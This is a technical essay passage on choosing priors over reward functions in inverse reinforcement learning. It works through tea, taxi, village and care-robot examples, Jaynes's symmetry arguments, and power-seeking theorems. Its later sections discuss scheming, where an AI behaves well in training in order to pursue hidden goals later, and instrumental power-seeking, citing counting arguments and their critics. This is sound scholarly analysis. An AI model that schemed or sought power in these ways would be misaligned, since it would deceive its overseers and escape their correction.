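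The method scales very well. According to Rawat and Rust, a team working on Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in global route quality. This is strong evidence that such models predict and recommend routes usefully in the conditions that produced the data, but good fit doesn't show that they would still do so if those conditions changed. Rawat and Rust point out that a trivial reward function, $\hat r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a\mid s)$, fits any observed behaviour perfectly, because it rewards each action according to how often people take it in a given state. If a driver turns left at the church to get home, and the council then rebuilds the junction so that the left turn leads out of town, this reward function would still favour turning left.

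## A flat prior depends on how rewards are described

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, keeps a distribution over reward functions, so the user has to choose a prior explicitly. Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors and give a reason for each. Maximum entropy can justify any of them, depending on what the user claims to know about the rewards and how the user initially describes them.

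### Bayesian IRL and its menu of priors

The method makes two assumptions about the person. The person is trying to collect reward rather than experimenting, and follows one fixed policy that doesn't change with time or experience. Under a fixed policy, each observed choice is independent of the others once we know the reward function, so the learner can multiply their probabilities. With the noisy model from Ana's kitchen, the likelihood of the observed choices $O$ is

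$$P(O \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,b)}}$$

Brown and Niekum (2017) write it this way in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ramachandran and Amir absorb the denominators into one overall constant, which their sampling method never computes because it needs only ratios of probabilities. But the denominators vary with the reward function, so they can't be treated as a constant. Raising the reward of coffee, for example, raises the denominator at Ana's counter even if she never makes coffee. The denominators also cancel out any constant added to every reward. Without them, raising every reward would make a reward function look more probable whatever Ana did.

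For the prior, Ramachandran and Amir start from independent rewards with the same distribution for every state, and then offer a choice of distributions:

| Prior on each state's reward | Their reason for it |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | The user is completely agnostic |
| Constant density with no limits | The user doesn't want to name an $R_{\max}$ |
| Gaussian or Laplacian, centred on zero | In many real problems most states have negligible rewards |
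| Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range | In planning problems most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones |

The unlimited flat prior isn't a probability distribution, because its total is infinite. Updating on evidence can sometimes produce a posterior with a finite total, but Ana's choices in the kitchen can't, because they don't reveal a constant added to every reward. The posterior stays flat along an infinite line, so its total is still infinite.

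The Beta prior doesn't fit the reason given for it very well. Ramachandran and Amir's formula is symmetric, with about 20% of states in the top tenth of the reward range and 20% in the bottom tenth. In a maze with 100 states, that implies about 20 goals with near-maximum reward, which is more than "a few". The formula also excludes negative rewards, because its range starts at zero. An asymmetric Beta distribution over a wider range would be closer to what they describe.

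Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat most of these priors for a system that learns how people or vehicles normally move and flags unusual trips. They suggest the uniform prior for users who know only the range of the rewards, and the Gaussian or Laplacian for users who "prefer rewards to be close to some specific values". The reason for choosing the Gaussian or Laplacian is therefore the modeller's preference, which may have little to do with what the traveller wants.

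### Each constraint gives a different prior

Why does maximum entropy lead to these particular shapes? Suppose for now that the base measure is flat over the reward $r$ itself, and that the user knows the average of some quantity $f(r)$. The calculation that gave the distribution over taxi routes then gives

$$p(r) = \frac{e^{\lambda f(r)}}{Z}$$

where the user sets $\lambda$ so that the average comes out right. Everything depends on $f$:

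- If the user knows only the range, there is no $f$, and $p(r)$ is constant. This is the uniform prior.
- If the user knows that the mean is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2$, then $f(r) = r^2$ and $p(r) \propto e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. This is the Gaussian.
- If the user knows that the average distance from zero is $b$, then $f(r) = |r|$ and $p(r) \propto e^{-|r|/b}$. This is the Laplacian.
- With $x = r/R_{\max}$, knowing the averages of $\ln x$ and $\ln(1-x)$ gives a Beta distribution.

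The list could continue indefinitely, because any density $p$ maximises entropy if the constraint fixes the average of $\ln p$. "Maximum entropy" on its own therefore doesn't select a prior.

Jaynes would object that nobody knows the average of $\ln p$. He restricts the principle to testable information, meaning statements that we can check against any proposed distribution and find either satisfied or violated. The restriction is sensible, but Ramachandran and Amir's reasons don't meet it either. "Most states have negligible rewards" becomes testable only when somebody replaces it with a number, such as the variance or the average distance from zero. Fixing the variance gives a Gaussian, and fixing the average distance gives a Laplacian. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the Gaussian puts about 3 in 1,000 states more than 3 units from zero, and the Laplacian about 14. The verbal statement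 gives a user no reason to prefer either number, but choosing the average distance makes strong likes and dislikes about five times as common.

### Independence is a claim about preferences

The constraints above concern one reward at a time. To see where independence comes from, take two rewards with fixed individual distributions. Their joint entropy is

$$H(R_1,R_2) = H(R_1) + H(R_2) - I(R_1;R_2)$$

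The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much we would learn about one reward from knowing the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The individual distributions fix the first two terms, so the joint entropy is highest when the mutual information is zero.

This reasoning underlies the prior that treats Ana's tastes for Earl Grey and Assam as unrelated. It's valid only if the person choosing the prior has no information about how the two tastes are related, and someone designing a household assistant usually has some. Jaynes says the maximum-entropy principle can easily incorporate information about correlations when it's available.

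Ramachandran and Amir include such information for their adventure games, where a state records facts such as whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked. They use a prior from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J\sum_{\text{neighbours}} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

Neighbours are states that differ in one fact, and a negative $J$ makes their rewards tend to agree. This prior has the same exponential form as before, with constraints on the average product of neighbouring rewards and on the average reward, so it is also a maximum-entropy prior. In simulated games it recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors. The right knowledge about correlations therefore helps, at least in games with this kind of structure. Two maximum-entropy priors also gave noticeably different answers from the same behaviour.

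### Wine, water and chords

Even if a user knows only the range and accepts independence, so that the uniform prior seems like the only candidate, we still have to decide what it is uniform over.

An old puzzle, which Jaynes credits to the mathematician Richard von Mises, shows the difficulty. A jug holds wine and water, and at least half of it is wine. How likely is it that at least three quarters is wine? The fraction of wine lies between 1/2 and 1, so if every fraction is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could describe the jug by its ratio of water to wine, which lies between 0 and 1. The jug is at least three quarters wine when this ratio is at most 1/3, so if every ratio is equally likely, the answer is 1/3.

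The general rule is short. Let $y$ be another way of describing the same quantity $x$. A small range of $x$ and the matching range of $y$ are the same event, so they must have the same probability, $p_Y(y)\,|dy| = p_X(x)\,|dx|$. Therefore

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

If $p_X$ is constant, $p_Y$ is constant only when $dx/dy$ is constant, so $y$ must be $x$ multiplied by one number and shifted by another. For the jug, the fraction of wine is $x = 1/(1+y)$ and $p_X = 2$, so $p_Y(y) = 2/(1+y)^2$. A flat prior on the fraction therefore makes ratios near 0 four times as probable as ratios near 1.

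The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angles of its endpoints are uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle.

Maximising entropy doesn't solve either puzzle. Maximising $-\int p \ln p$ gives a flat distribution over whichever variable we integrate over, whether that is the fraction of wine or the ratio. Jaynes's formula with the base measure $m(x)$ gives consistent answers in both descriptions, because $m$ transforms the same way as $p$ when we change variables. But we still have to choose the description in which $m$ is flat.

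### Safety against speed

Rewards have the same problem. For example, a driverless taxi may need to learn how a passenger trades safety against speed. The reward of a ride is $w_s \times \text{safety} + w_v \times \text{speed}$, with both weights positive. Before the first ride, how likely is it that the passenger weights safety more than four times as much as speed?

It depends on what the designer makes flat. Write $\rho = w_s/w_v$ for the ratio of the weights:

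| Flat over | When $\rho$ exceeds 4 | Density of $\rho$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both weights, each between 0 and 1 | In a triangle with area 1/8 | $\tfrac12$ up to 1, then $\tfrac{1}{2\rho^2}$ | 12.5% |
| The direction of $(w_s, w_v)$, from 0° to 90° | Within 14.0° of the safety axis | $\tfrac{2}{\pi(1+\rho^2)}$ | 15.6% |
| Safety's share of the total weight | Share above 0.8 | $\tfrac{1}{(1+\rho)^2}$ | 20% |

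All three designers think the passenger is equally likely to care more about safety or more about speed, but they disagree about how common very cautious passengers are. The last designer expects 60% more of them than the first. Suppose the passenger, who chooses perfectly, then picks one extra unit of safety over one extra unit of speed. This rules out every ratio below 1, so the designers' probabilities that the passenger is very cautious double to 25%, 31% and 40%. A taxi that takes the slow, careful road whenever this probability is above a third would take it only under the last designer's prior.

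The units matter as well. Suppose the designer switches from measuring speed in minutes saved to measuring it in blocks of two minutes. A block is worth twice as much as a minute, so $w_v$ doubles, and a passenger who weighted safety four times as much as speed now weights it only twice as much, even though their preferences haven't changed. If safety's share is flat in the new units, the probability that the passenger is at least this cautious is 33%, up from 20%.

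Brown and Niekum had to make this choice when bounding how much worse a robot's policy could be than the best policy for the person who demonstrated the task. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged but scales the loss by that number, so they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. They then use a uniform prior, which for two positive weights is the prior over shares in the table. They leave other priors to future work.

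The choice of description matters much more when there are more features. Suppose there are ten, and consider the probability that one feature carries more than half of the total weight, as it would for a passenger who cares about safety above all else. If the weights are uniform on the set where their absolute values sum to 1, this probability is $10/2^9$, or about 1 in 51. If each weight is instead independent and uniform between −1 and 1, it is $1/9!$, or about 1 in 363,000. Both priors are flat, but the second makes such single-minded people about 7,000 times rarer.

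Under a flat prior, the posterior peaks at the maximum-likelihood reward function, which is the same in every description, so learners that use only the peak are unaffected by the choice of description. Oh and Iyengar observe that most non-Bayesian IRL methods amount to finding the posterior's peak under some prior. They also cite a finding that the average over the posterior can recommend behaviour inconsistent with the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir prefer averages because the posterior often has several peaks, so no single peak represents it well. Averages do depend on the description, and so does Brown and Niekum's bound, which is a percentile of the loss under the posterior. The choice of description therefore affects learners that report their uncertainty, which are more useful for safety than those that report only their best guess.

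### Flat parts, narrow whole

A prior can also be flat over each part of a reward function but far from flat over the whole. Suppose the taxi company describes a ride by 100 features, such as temperature, noise and legroom, and the passenger's weight on each is independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If a ride has every feature to the same degree, its reward, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the average of the 100 weights.

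Each weight has a variance of 1/3, so the average has a variance of 1/300 and a standard deviation of about 0.058. The average of this many independent weights is approximately normally distributed, so it lies within about 0.11 of zero with 95% probability. The designer meant to assume nothing about the passenger's tastes, but is now almost certain that the passenger will be close to indifferent to this ride. A flat prior directly on the ride's overall reward would give that range only an 11% probability.

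The average varies so little mostly because the weights are assumed to be independent. If each pair of weights had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.26, more than four times as large. A modest tendency for some passengers to be easily pleased and others to be hard to please would be enough to produce that correlation. If the weights are independent, the designer can't put a flat prior on both the weights and the overall reward, and so has to choose between them.

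### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes knew these puzzles and thought we could resolve them by being more careful about what we are ignorant of. He accepted that it is dangerous to judge by intuition which events are equally likely, so he proposed looking for changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one. Two people who face equivalent problems with the same information must assign the same probabilities, and this can be enough to determine the distribution.

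For example, suppose two observers want to estimate the rate $\lambda$ of some process, but their watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, both must use the same prior density $f$. If one observer's rates are always $q$ times the other's, the change-of-variables rule then requires $f(\lambda) = q f(q\lambda)$. The solution is $f(\lambda) \propto 1/\lambda$, which is flat over the logarithm of the rate. For an unknown position, the equivalent problems differ by a shift, so the prior is flat over the position itself.

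Jaynes's method doesn't always give a flat prior. For the unknown probability $\theta$ that an experiment succeeds, he derives a density proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which rises steeply near 0 and 1. He interprets the flat prior on $\theta$ as the state of knowledge of someone who has already seen one success and one failure.

*The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) applies this to Bertrand's chords by imagining long straws thrown at a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on them. Uniform angles fail this test, because straws with uniform angles on one circle would not have them on a smaller circle inside it. Uniform midpoints pass when the circle changes size but fail when it moves slightly. Only uniform distances pass both ways, which makes the answer 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler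 tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle, and the results of 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction very closely.

The straws are an impressive demonstration, but they also add a way of making chords to Bertrand's problem. Suppose we throw darts instead, and draw the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. If the darts are spread evenly over the floor, moving or resizing the circle makes no difference, and the answer is 1/4. If we choose each end of the chord by spinning a pointer at the centre, the answer is 1/3. So critics of Jaynes argue that the symmetries determine an answer only after someone has chosen a way of making chords, which was the original disagreement. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, sorts the attempted solutions into two strategies. The well-posing strategy, of which Jaynes is his main example, tries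 to show that the problem has one answer. The distinction strategy separates the different problems that Bertrand's words could describe. Its main proponent is the philosopher Louis Marinoff, and Shackel argues that Marinoff's attempt fails.

Jaynes didn't claim to have a general solution. He could not see how to apply the method to wine and water, and suggested that the problem might have so many symmetries that no distribution satisfies them all. In his later chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2003), he still called the task of turning information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

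Jaynes's reasoning about straws is also hard to apply to people. He explains that his prediction succeeded because the thrower lacked skill. A person would need very fine control to throw straws that fall differently on two neighbouring circles, so we should expect the symmetric pattern. Nothing suggests that upbringing, culture and biology shape what people want in the way an unskilled throw scatters straws. Even if a symmetric prior correctly expressed what a designer knows, we would have no reason to expect people's preferences to follow it.

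### Which symmetries do rewards have?

Still, Jaynes's method gives the best available argument for a particular base measure, so it's worth applying to rewards. There are three obvious candidates for the symmetry it requires.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the person can't end the process early. But if taxi passengers can choose the length of their ride, an extra 5 units of reward per minute will make them want a longer one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but under the noisy model, a larger multiple makes choices more reliable unless $\alpha$ shrinks to match. The third candidate is relabelling, which swaps the names of two states.

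None of these is enough to choose among the priors for the taxi. The weights don't include a constant term, so adding a constant is irrelevant. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change their ratio, so it doesn't determine which ratios are likely. Swapping safety and speed requires only that a ratio above 4 be as probable as a ratio below 1/4, and the answers 12.5%, 15.6% and 20% all satisfy this.

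The general reason, given by Jaynes, is that symmetries with fewer parameters than the problem determine the prior only partly. With $N$ states, shifting and rescaling fix two of the $N$ numbers in a reward function, and swapping labels fixes no more. If the states are tea, coffee and cocoa, we can shift and rescale Ana's rewards so that her favourite gets 1 and her least favourite gets 0, which leaves only the reward of the middle drink. One prior could put that reward close to 1 for nearly everybody, so that people have one drink they dislike and two they like almost equally. Another could put it close to 0. Both priors respect all of these symmetries. With 100 states, the symmetries would leave 98 such numbers undetermined.

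A designer could add a symmetry. The units of safety and speed are arbitrary, as the two-minute blocks showed, so perhaps the prior should stay the same when we change either unit separately. By the argument about the watches, the density is then proportional to $1/(w_s w_v)$, which is flat over the logarithm of the ratio. But its total is infinite, so the designer has to limit the ratio. If the ratio lies between 1/100 and 100, the probability that it exceeds 4 is 35%. If it lies between 1/1,000 and 1,000, the probability is 40%, and it approaches 50% as the limits widen. Jaynes would say that a density with an infinite total supplies only the base measure and doesn't describe anyone's actual beliefs, so information about the range has to come from elsewhere. This is a fair defence, but here that information determines much of the answer.

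Relabelling, the most innocent-looking of the three, is harmless when the states are just called $s_1$ and $s_2$. But suppose a care robot is learning what a patient wants, and the two states are health and illness. Every prior with independent, identically distributed rewards treats these states as interchangeable, so it makes the patient as likely to prefer illness as health. Suppose the preference has a strength of 1 either way, as in Ana's kitchen. The patient then skips a dose of medicine, which has a probability of 0.73 if the patient prefers illness and 0.27 if the patient prefers health. The robot now assigns a 73% probability to the patient wanting to be ill. If its prior probability for that preference had been 1%, the skipped dose would have raised it only to 2.7%, and the robot would do better to look for another explanation, such as side effects.

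The choice of states makes this worse. If the designer replaces illness with influenza, migraine and a broken leg, the prior makes each of the four states equally likely to be the patient's favourite. The probability that the patient would most like to be ill or injured rises from 50% to 75% because the designer listed three states instead of one.

By Jaynes's own standard, these are mistakes in applying the method. He writes that if a change makes the problem look different to us, we weren't completely ignorant, and swapping health with illness does make it look different. He also thinks it inconsistent to leave out relevant information we have. So his argument supports treating states alike only when the designer knows nothing about them except their labels. A designer who knows what the states are has to specify how much more often people prefer health to illness, and by how much, and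 can't get those numbers from symmetry.

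## What a flat prior predicts people will do

A designer without those numbers may still prefer a flat prior, on the ground that it at least leaves open what people will do. But a prior over rewards has consequences for behaviour, and they are usually not flat. The argument goes like this:

1. A prior over reward functions and a model of behaviour together determine how probable each way of behaving is.
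2. Some ways of behaving are best for a larger share of the reward functions than others.
3. So a flat prior makes some ways of behaving more probable than others before the learner has observed anybody.

The first premise is just the rule for averaging probabilities:

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = \int P(\text{behaviour}\mid R)\,P(R)\,dR$$

The prior and the likelihood both appear in Bayes' rule, so anyone who can update on Ana making tea can also compute how likely she was to make it. Statisticians call the result the prior predictive distribution. The second premise doesn't always hold. If Ana always picks the drink with the higher reward, a flat prior gives tea and coffee a probability of one half each. But Lazzati and Metelli prove that two states are enough for the premise to hold.

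### A village and a city

Think of state 1 as a village and state 2 as a city. Each year Ben can stay in the village or move to the city. The move is permanent, and once there he works in either a bakery or a bookshop each year. Four numbers describe his tastes: one each for staying, for the year of the move, for the bakery and for the bookshop. The prior makes them independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and Ben chooses perfectly. Staying for ever is best for him if

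$$r_{\text{stay}} \geq (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{move}} + \gamma \max(r_{\text{bakery}}, r_{\text{bookshop}})$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the year of the move stops mattering, and Ben goes wherever the highest of the other three rewards is. The six possible orders of those three rewards are equally likely.

| Ben's plan | Best when | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay (but choose the bakery if ever in the city) | stay > bakery > bookshop | 1/6 |
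| Stay (but choose the bookshop if ever in the city) | stay > bookshop > bakery | 1/6 |
| Move and choose the bakery | bakery is highest | 1/3 |
| Move and choose the bookshop | bookshop is highest | 1/3 |

Lazzati and Metelli calculate the first row as a volume of 8/3 inside a cube of volume 16, and the other rows follow from the same six orders. The flat prior gives a probability of 2/3 that Ben moves to the city, where there are more things to do. An even distribution over the plans would give each one a probability of 1/4.

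Ben is more likely to move than stay even if he isn't extremely patient. Since $r_{\text{stay}}$ is uniform, it exceeds a threshold $x$ with probability $(1-x)/2$. The threshold in the inequality averages $\gamma/3$, because the larger of two such rewards averages 1/3. So Ben moves with probability $1/2 + \gamma/6$, which is 65% when $\gamma = 0.9$. The number of jobs matters more than his patience. If the designer lists ten jobs in the city, an extremely patient Ben moves with probability 10/11.

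Giving each plan 1/4 may not be the right standard, though. If Ben stays in the village, nobody finds out which job he would have taken, so an observer can see only three different lives. The flat prior gives each of them 1/3, which makes it even over lives but uneven over plans. Lazzati and Metelli go on to design a prior that is even over plans, and it gives Ben a 1/2 chance of staying. Whether a prior is even over behaviour depends on how we describe behaviour, and the same is true of rewards.

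Lazzati and Metelli give a second example, using rewards that depend only on the state, as Ramachandran and Amir's do. Suppose Ben has two homes and decides each year whether to stay or switch. Switching every year is optimal only if the two homes have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero. Any prior with a smooth density, flat or not, gives the same result, because rewards that depend only on the state can't represent a person who likes change for its own sake.

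### People who choose noisily

Under the noisy model, with $\alpha\gamma = 1$ as before, Ana makes tea on a fraction $1/(1+e^{-d})$ of mornings. Pairs of rewards with the same difference $d$ form a line across the square of possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli compare two such lines in an equivalent problem with one state and two actions. The line for a person who chooses each action half the time has length 2, measured along one side of the square. If the person chooses the first action a third of the time, the length is $2 - \ln 2$, or about 1.31. A flat prior over rewards therefore gives more weight to people who divide their choices evenly.

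By how much depends on the range of the rewards:

| Prior | Tea on between 1/3 and 2/3 of mornings | Tea on under 1% or over 99% of mornings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards uniform from −1 to 1 | 57% | 0% |
| Rewards uniform from −10 to 10 | 7% | 59% |
| Tea share itself uniform | 33% | 2% |

With the narrow range, Ana's rewards can differ by at most 2, so her probability of choosing tea can't exceed 88%. The probability that she drinks tea every day for a year is then below 1 in $10^{20}$. With the wide range, the prior makes it likely that she almost always has the same drink. Ramachandran and Amir's completely agnostic user has to set an upper limit for the rewards, and therefore has to make an assumption about how much people vary their choices.

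### "Most reward functions"

Ben's tendency to move doesn't depend on uniform rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that covers cases like his and holds even when we know exactly which three reward values are involved.

Suppose the rewards of the village and the two city jobs, at the bakery and the bookshop, are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six ways to assign them, two put the 10 on the village and four put it on a city job, so moving to the city is better in four of the six. The same count holds for any three different numbers. Turner and colleagues call the full list of reassignments the orbit of a reward function. They write that "most reward functions" favour an option when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative.

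The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that its policy maximises average reward over the long run. It compares two sets of long-run patterns available to the agent, where a pattern records the share of time the agent spends in each state. One set must contain a copy of the other once we swap some of the state labels. For example, the set {bakery, bookshop} contains a copy of {village}, because we can swap "village" and "bakery". Neither set may share states with the other patterns that could be best. Under these conditions, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues also have results for agents that discount the future, but those need stricter symmetries, which they describe as hard to satisfy.

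A prior that treats states as interchangeable gives every member of an orbit the same density, so the count of four to two becomes a probability of 2/3, whatever the shape of the prior. The uniform, Gaussian, Laplacian and Beta priors that Ramachandran and Amir list all predict that a patient Ben moves with probability 2/3, as long as they make his rewards independent and identically distributed.

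If a prior doesn't treat states alike, the theorem still holds but predicts much less. If a designer is sure that Ben loves the village, most reassigned versions of that belief favour the city, but that is no reason to think Ben does. Turner and colleagues note that "most" counts each member of an orbit once, although some members may be more likely in practice, and that designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function. Predicting anything from the theorem therefore requires a roughly even distribution over which state gets which reward, though not a flat distribution over the size of rewards. This is the relabelling symmetry that made the care robot's patient as likely to prefer illness as health.

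### Options and power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and excluding the reward of the starting state. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent options has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

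The village has a power of 3/4 because Ben can still choose among all three lives from there. Moving to the city reduces his power to 2/3, so most reward functions favour a move that loses power. Turner and colleagues warn that their theorem concerns where agents end up rather than how they get there, and they give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. When each choice at a fork is final, most reward functions do favour the option with more power. If staying in the village meant giving up the city for good, Ben would have only one life open to him there and a power of 1/2, so moving would increase his power and most reward functions would favour it.

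This matters for the idea of instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have used to argue that advanced AI systems would seek power. Roughly, the idea is that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that when Bostrom states the idea, he goes from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal to the conclusion that the agent is likely to pursue it. For example, Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take. Similarly, keeping all three options open has value for Ben in his village, but he usually does better by using one of them.

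*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the prediction doesn't require people to be perfect optimisers. In its example, the video game character Pac-Man has three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The paper asks whether his way of deciding is retargetable, meaning that whenever some setting of his preferences makes him choose death, we can rearrange that setting so that he chooses a fruit. If each such setting has $n$ of these rearrangements, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings lead to fruit as to death.

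Noisy choice passes this test. If Ben picks each of his three lives with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a prior that treats them alike still gives him an average probability of 2/3 of ending up in the city. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a failure is a decision-maker that picks the same option whatever its parameters are. A man who stays in the village out of duty, and would do so however much he liked baking, is like this, so the theorem doesn't cover him.

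### No reason to save anything

The prior predicts what Ben will do for himself, but it also affects what an assistant would do for him, and that result is rather different.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that an assistant minimises its expected loss over a weighted set of reward functions by planning with their weighted average. Before anyone has observed Ben, the average over a cube from −1 to 1 is zero for every action in every state. The same is true of any prior symmetric around zero, including the Gaussian and Laplacian ones. Every plan therefore has an expected reward of zero.

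If Ben's house is on fire and a robot can carry out either his photo album or a stack of old newspapers, a flat prior gives it no reason to prefer the album. It also gives a care robot no reason to fetch its patient's medicine. If fetching the medicine uses a little electricity, and the designer has set a known penalty for using electricity, the robot should stay where it is.

Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase in the room, because breaking it closes off options. This is compatible with the robot's indifference. Their agent knows its reward function and picks the best option, so its expected reward is the mean of the highest reward available under each reward function. The robot has to choose before it knows the reward function, so it can only compare the options' mean rewards, which are all zero.

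A robot has a reason to avoid irreversible damage if it expects to learn more or leaves the decision to Ben. Suppose Ben can later keep his vase or throw it away, and each outcome has a reward between −1 and 1. An intact vase then has an expected reward of 1/3, against 0 for a broken one. But Ben can also keep or throw away whatever the robot brings out of the fire, so the album and the newspapers are each worth 1/3, and the robot is again indifferent between them. To prefer the album, it needs some information about what people tend to value.

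### Counting goals

A flat prior can get human preferences badly wrong. An observer who has never met a human and puts a flat prior over every goal that ranks possible arrangements of the universe would confidently predict that humans don't want to survive. Hardly any of those arrangements contain living humans, so for most goals the best arrangement doesn't either.

A flat prior over goals predicts either that creatures will try to live or that they will be content to die, depending on what the designer lists as an outcome. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid death. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of others. But if the outcomes are arrangements of the universe, those without any given creature vastly outnumber those with it, so a flat prior predicts that the creature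 will be content to die. Gallow also lets desires range over whole worlds, including ones in which the agent no longer exists, and he finds no general bias towards self-preservation.

A defender can reasonably say that a flat prior, like any prior, is only a starting point that people would revise once they had evidence. This defense doesn't help much where the evidence is uninformative, because the prior stays the same there. A defender who makes it also concedes that the starting point was badly wrong about humans, and so can no longer claim that it assumes nothing.

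Researchers have explored this in more depth in a dispute about AI systems. Some worry about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting it: a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, so in that sense there are "more" schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern as the inference that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

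Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. They consider a neural network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise. Networks that fail on new data can exist. Researchers produced some by deliberately rewarding that failure, and these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but otherwise did no better than chance. Ordinary training doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope conclude that it's a mistake to give every possibility equal probability merely because we have no reason to favour one, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps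 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of his argument more compelling. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out. They answer that people once made the same argument about networks that fail on new data.

Steven Byrnes makes a stronger reply in the discussion of the essay, building on a point by Evan Hubinger. He argues that we should count settings of the network, or programs, rather than functions. A simple function needs only a short specification, which leaves the remaining bits free to take any value, so many more settings produce it than produce a complex function. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks generalise, and the parody fails. But Byrnes thinks the worry about goals still holds. A capable schemer would give the right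 answers in training whatever its goal was, so training wouldn't select for one such goal over another, and there are far more unhelpful goals than helpful ones. He agrees that counting is negligible evidence if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

Another participant asks what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads, nearly all guesses about its probability of heads are wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 0.6. The participant also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to run to the right edge of a game level because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although a huge number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training data.

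The parody works well against a flat distribution over functions. It doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, because defeating an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope would need to derive that figure from facts about how training works, and Byrnes also needs such facts to justify his choice of what to count. A prior over human rewards needs similar support, since a designer can't tell from a count of possible preferences which ones people tend to have.

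### Is an uneven prediction a mistake?

A defender of flat priors could accept every number in Ben's case and argue that ignorance about a rational person's rewards should produce unequal predictions. If we know only that Ben will choose the life he likes best, then each of the three lives should get 1/3, so he will probably move. To give each of the four plans 1/4, we would have to believe there is a 1/2 chance that he prefers the village to both jobs, which is an odd belief about three unknown rewards.

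Gallow's work supports this. He assumes that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and finds that rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, avoid changes to its desires, and give it more choices later. Bias here means only a probability above $1/N$ when there are $N$ options, which can still be very low.

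This defence differs from Lazzati and Metelli on which variable should have the flat prior. Belrose and Pope discuss a rule from the philosopher Michael Huemer that would settle the question. If one variable explains another, the rule spreads probability evenly over the one that does the explaining. If Ben's tastes cause his choices, the flat prior belongs on rewards and the defence succeeds. But in Belrose and Pope's view of AI goals, behaviour comes first and goals are a way of summarising it. There would then be no special reason to put the flat prior on reward functions. For people, the answer probably depends on the choice. Hunger explains why Ben eats lunch, but if he takes the same seat on the bus every day, a "taste" for that seat may only describe the habit.

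The defence therefore shows that unequal predictions aren't a mistake in themselves. Even on this defence, the prior isn't neutral, because it favours some behaviours by assuming that village, bakery and bookshop are interchangeable. As with the patient's three illnesses, the prediction depends on how the options are listed. Counting the bakery's morning and evening shifts as separate jobs raises the probability that Ben moves to the city from 2/3 to 3/4. If he cares only about whether he lives in a city, so that he likes both jobs equally, the probability falls to 1/2. Our ignorance of Ben's tastes is no reason to choose one of these probabilities over another.

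### Does the bias average out?

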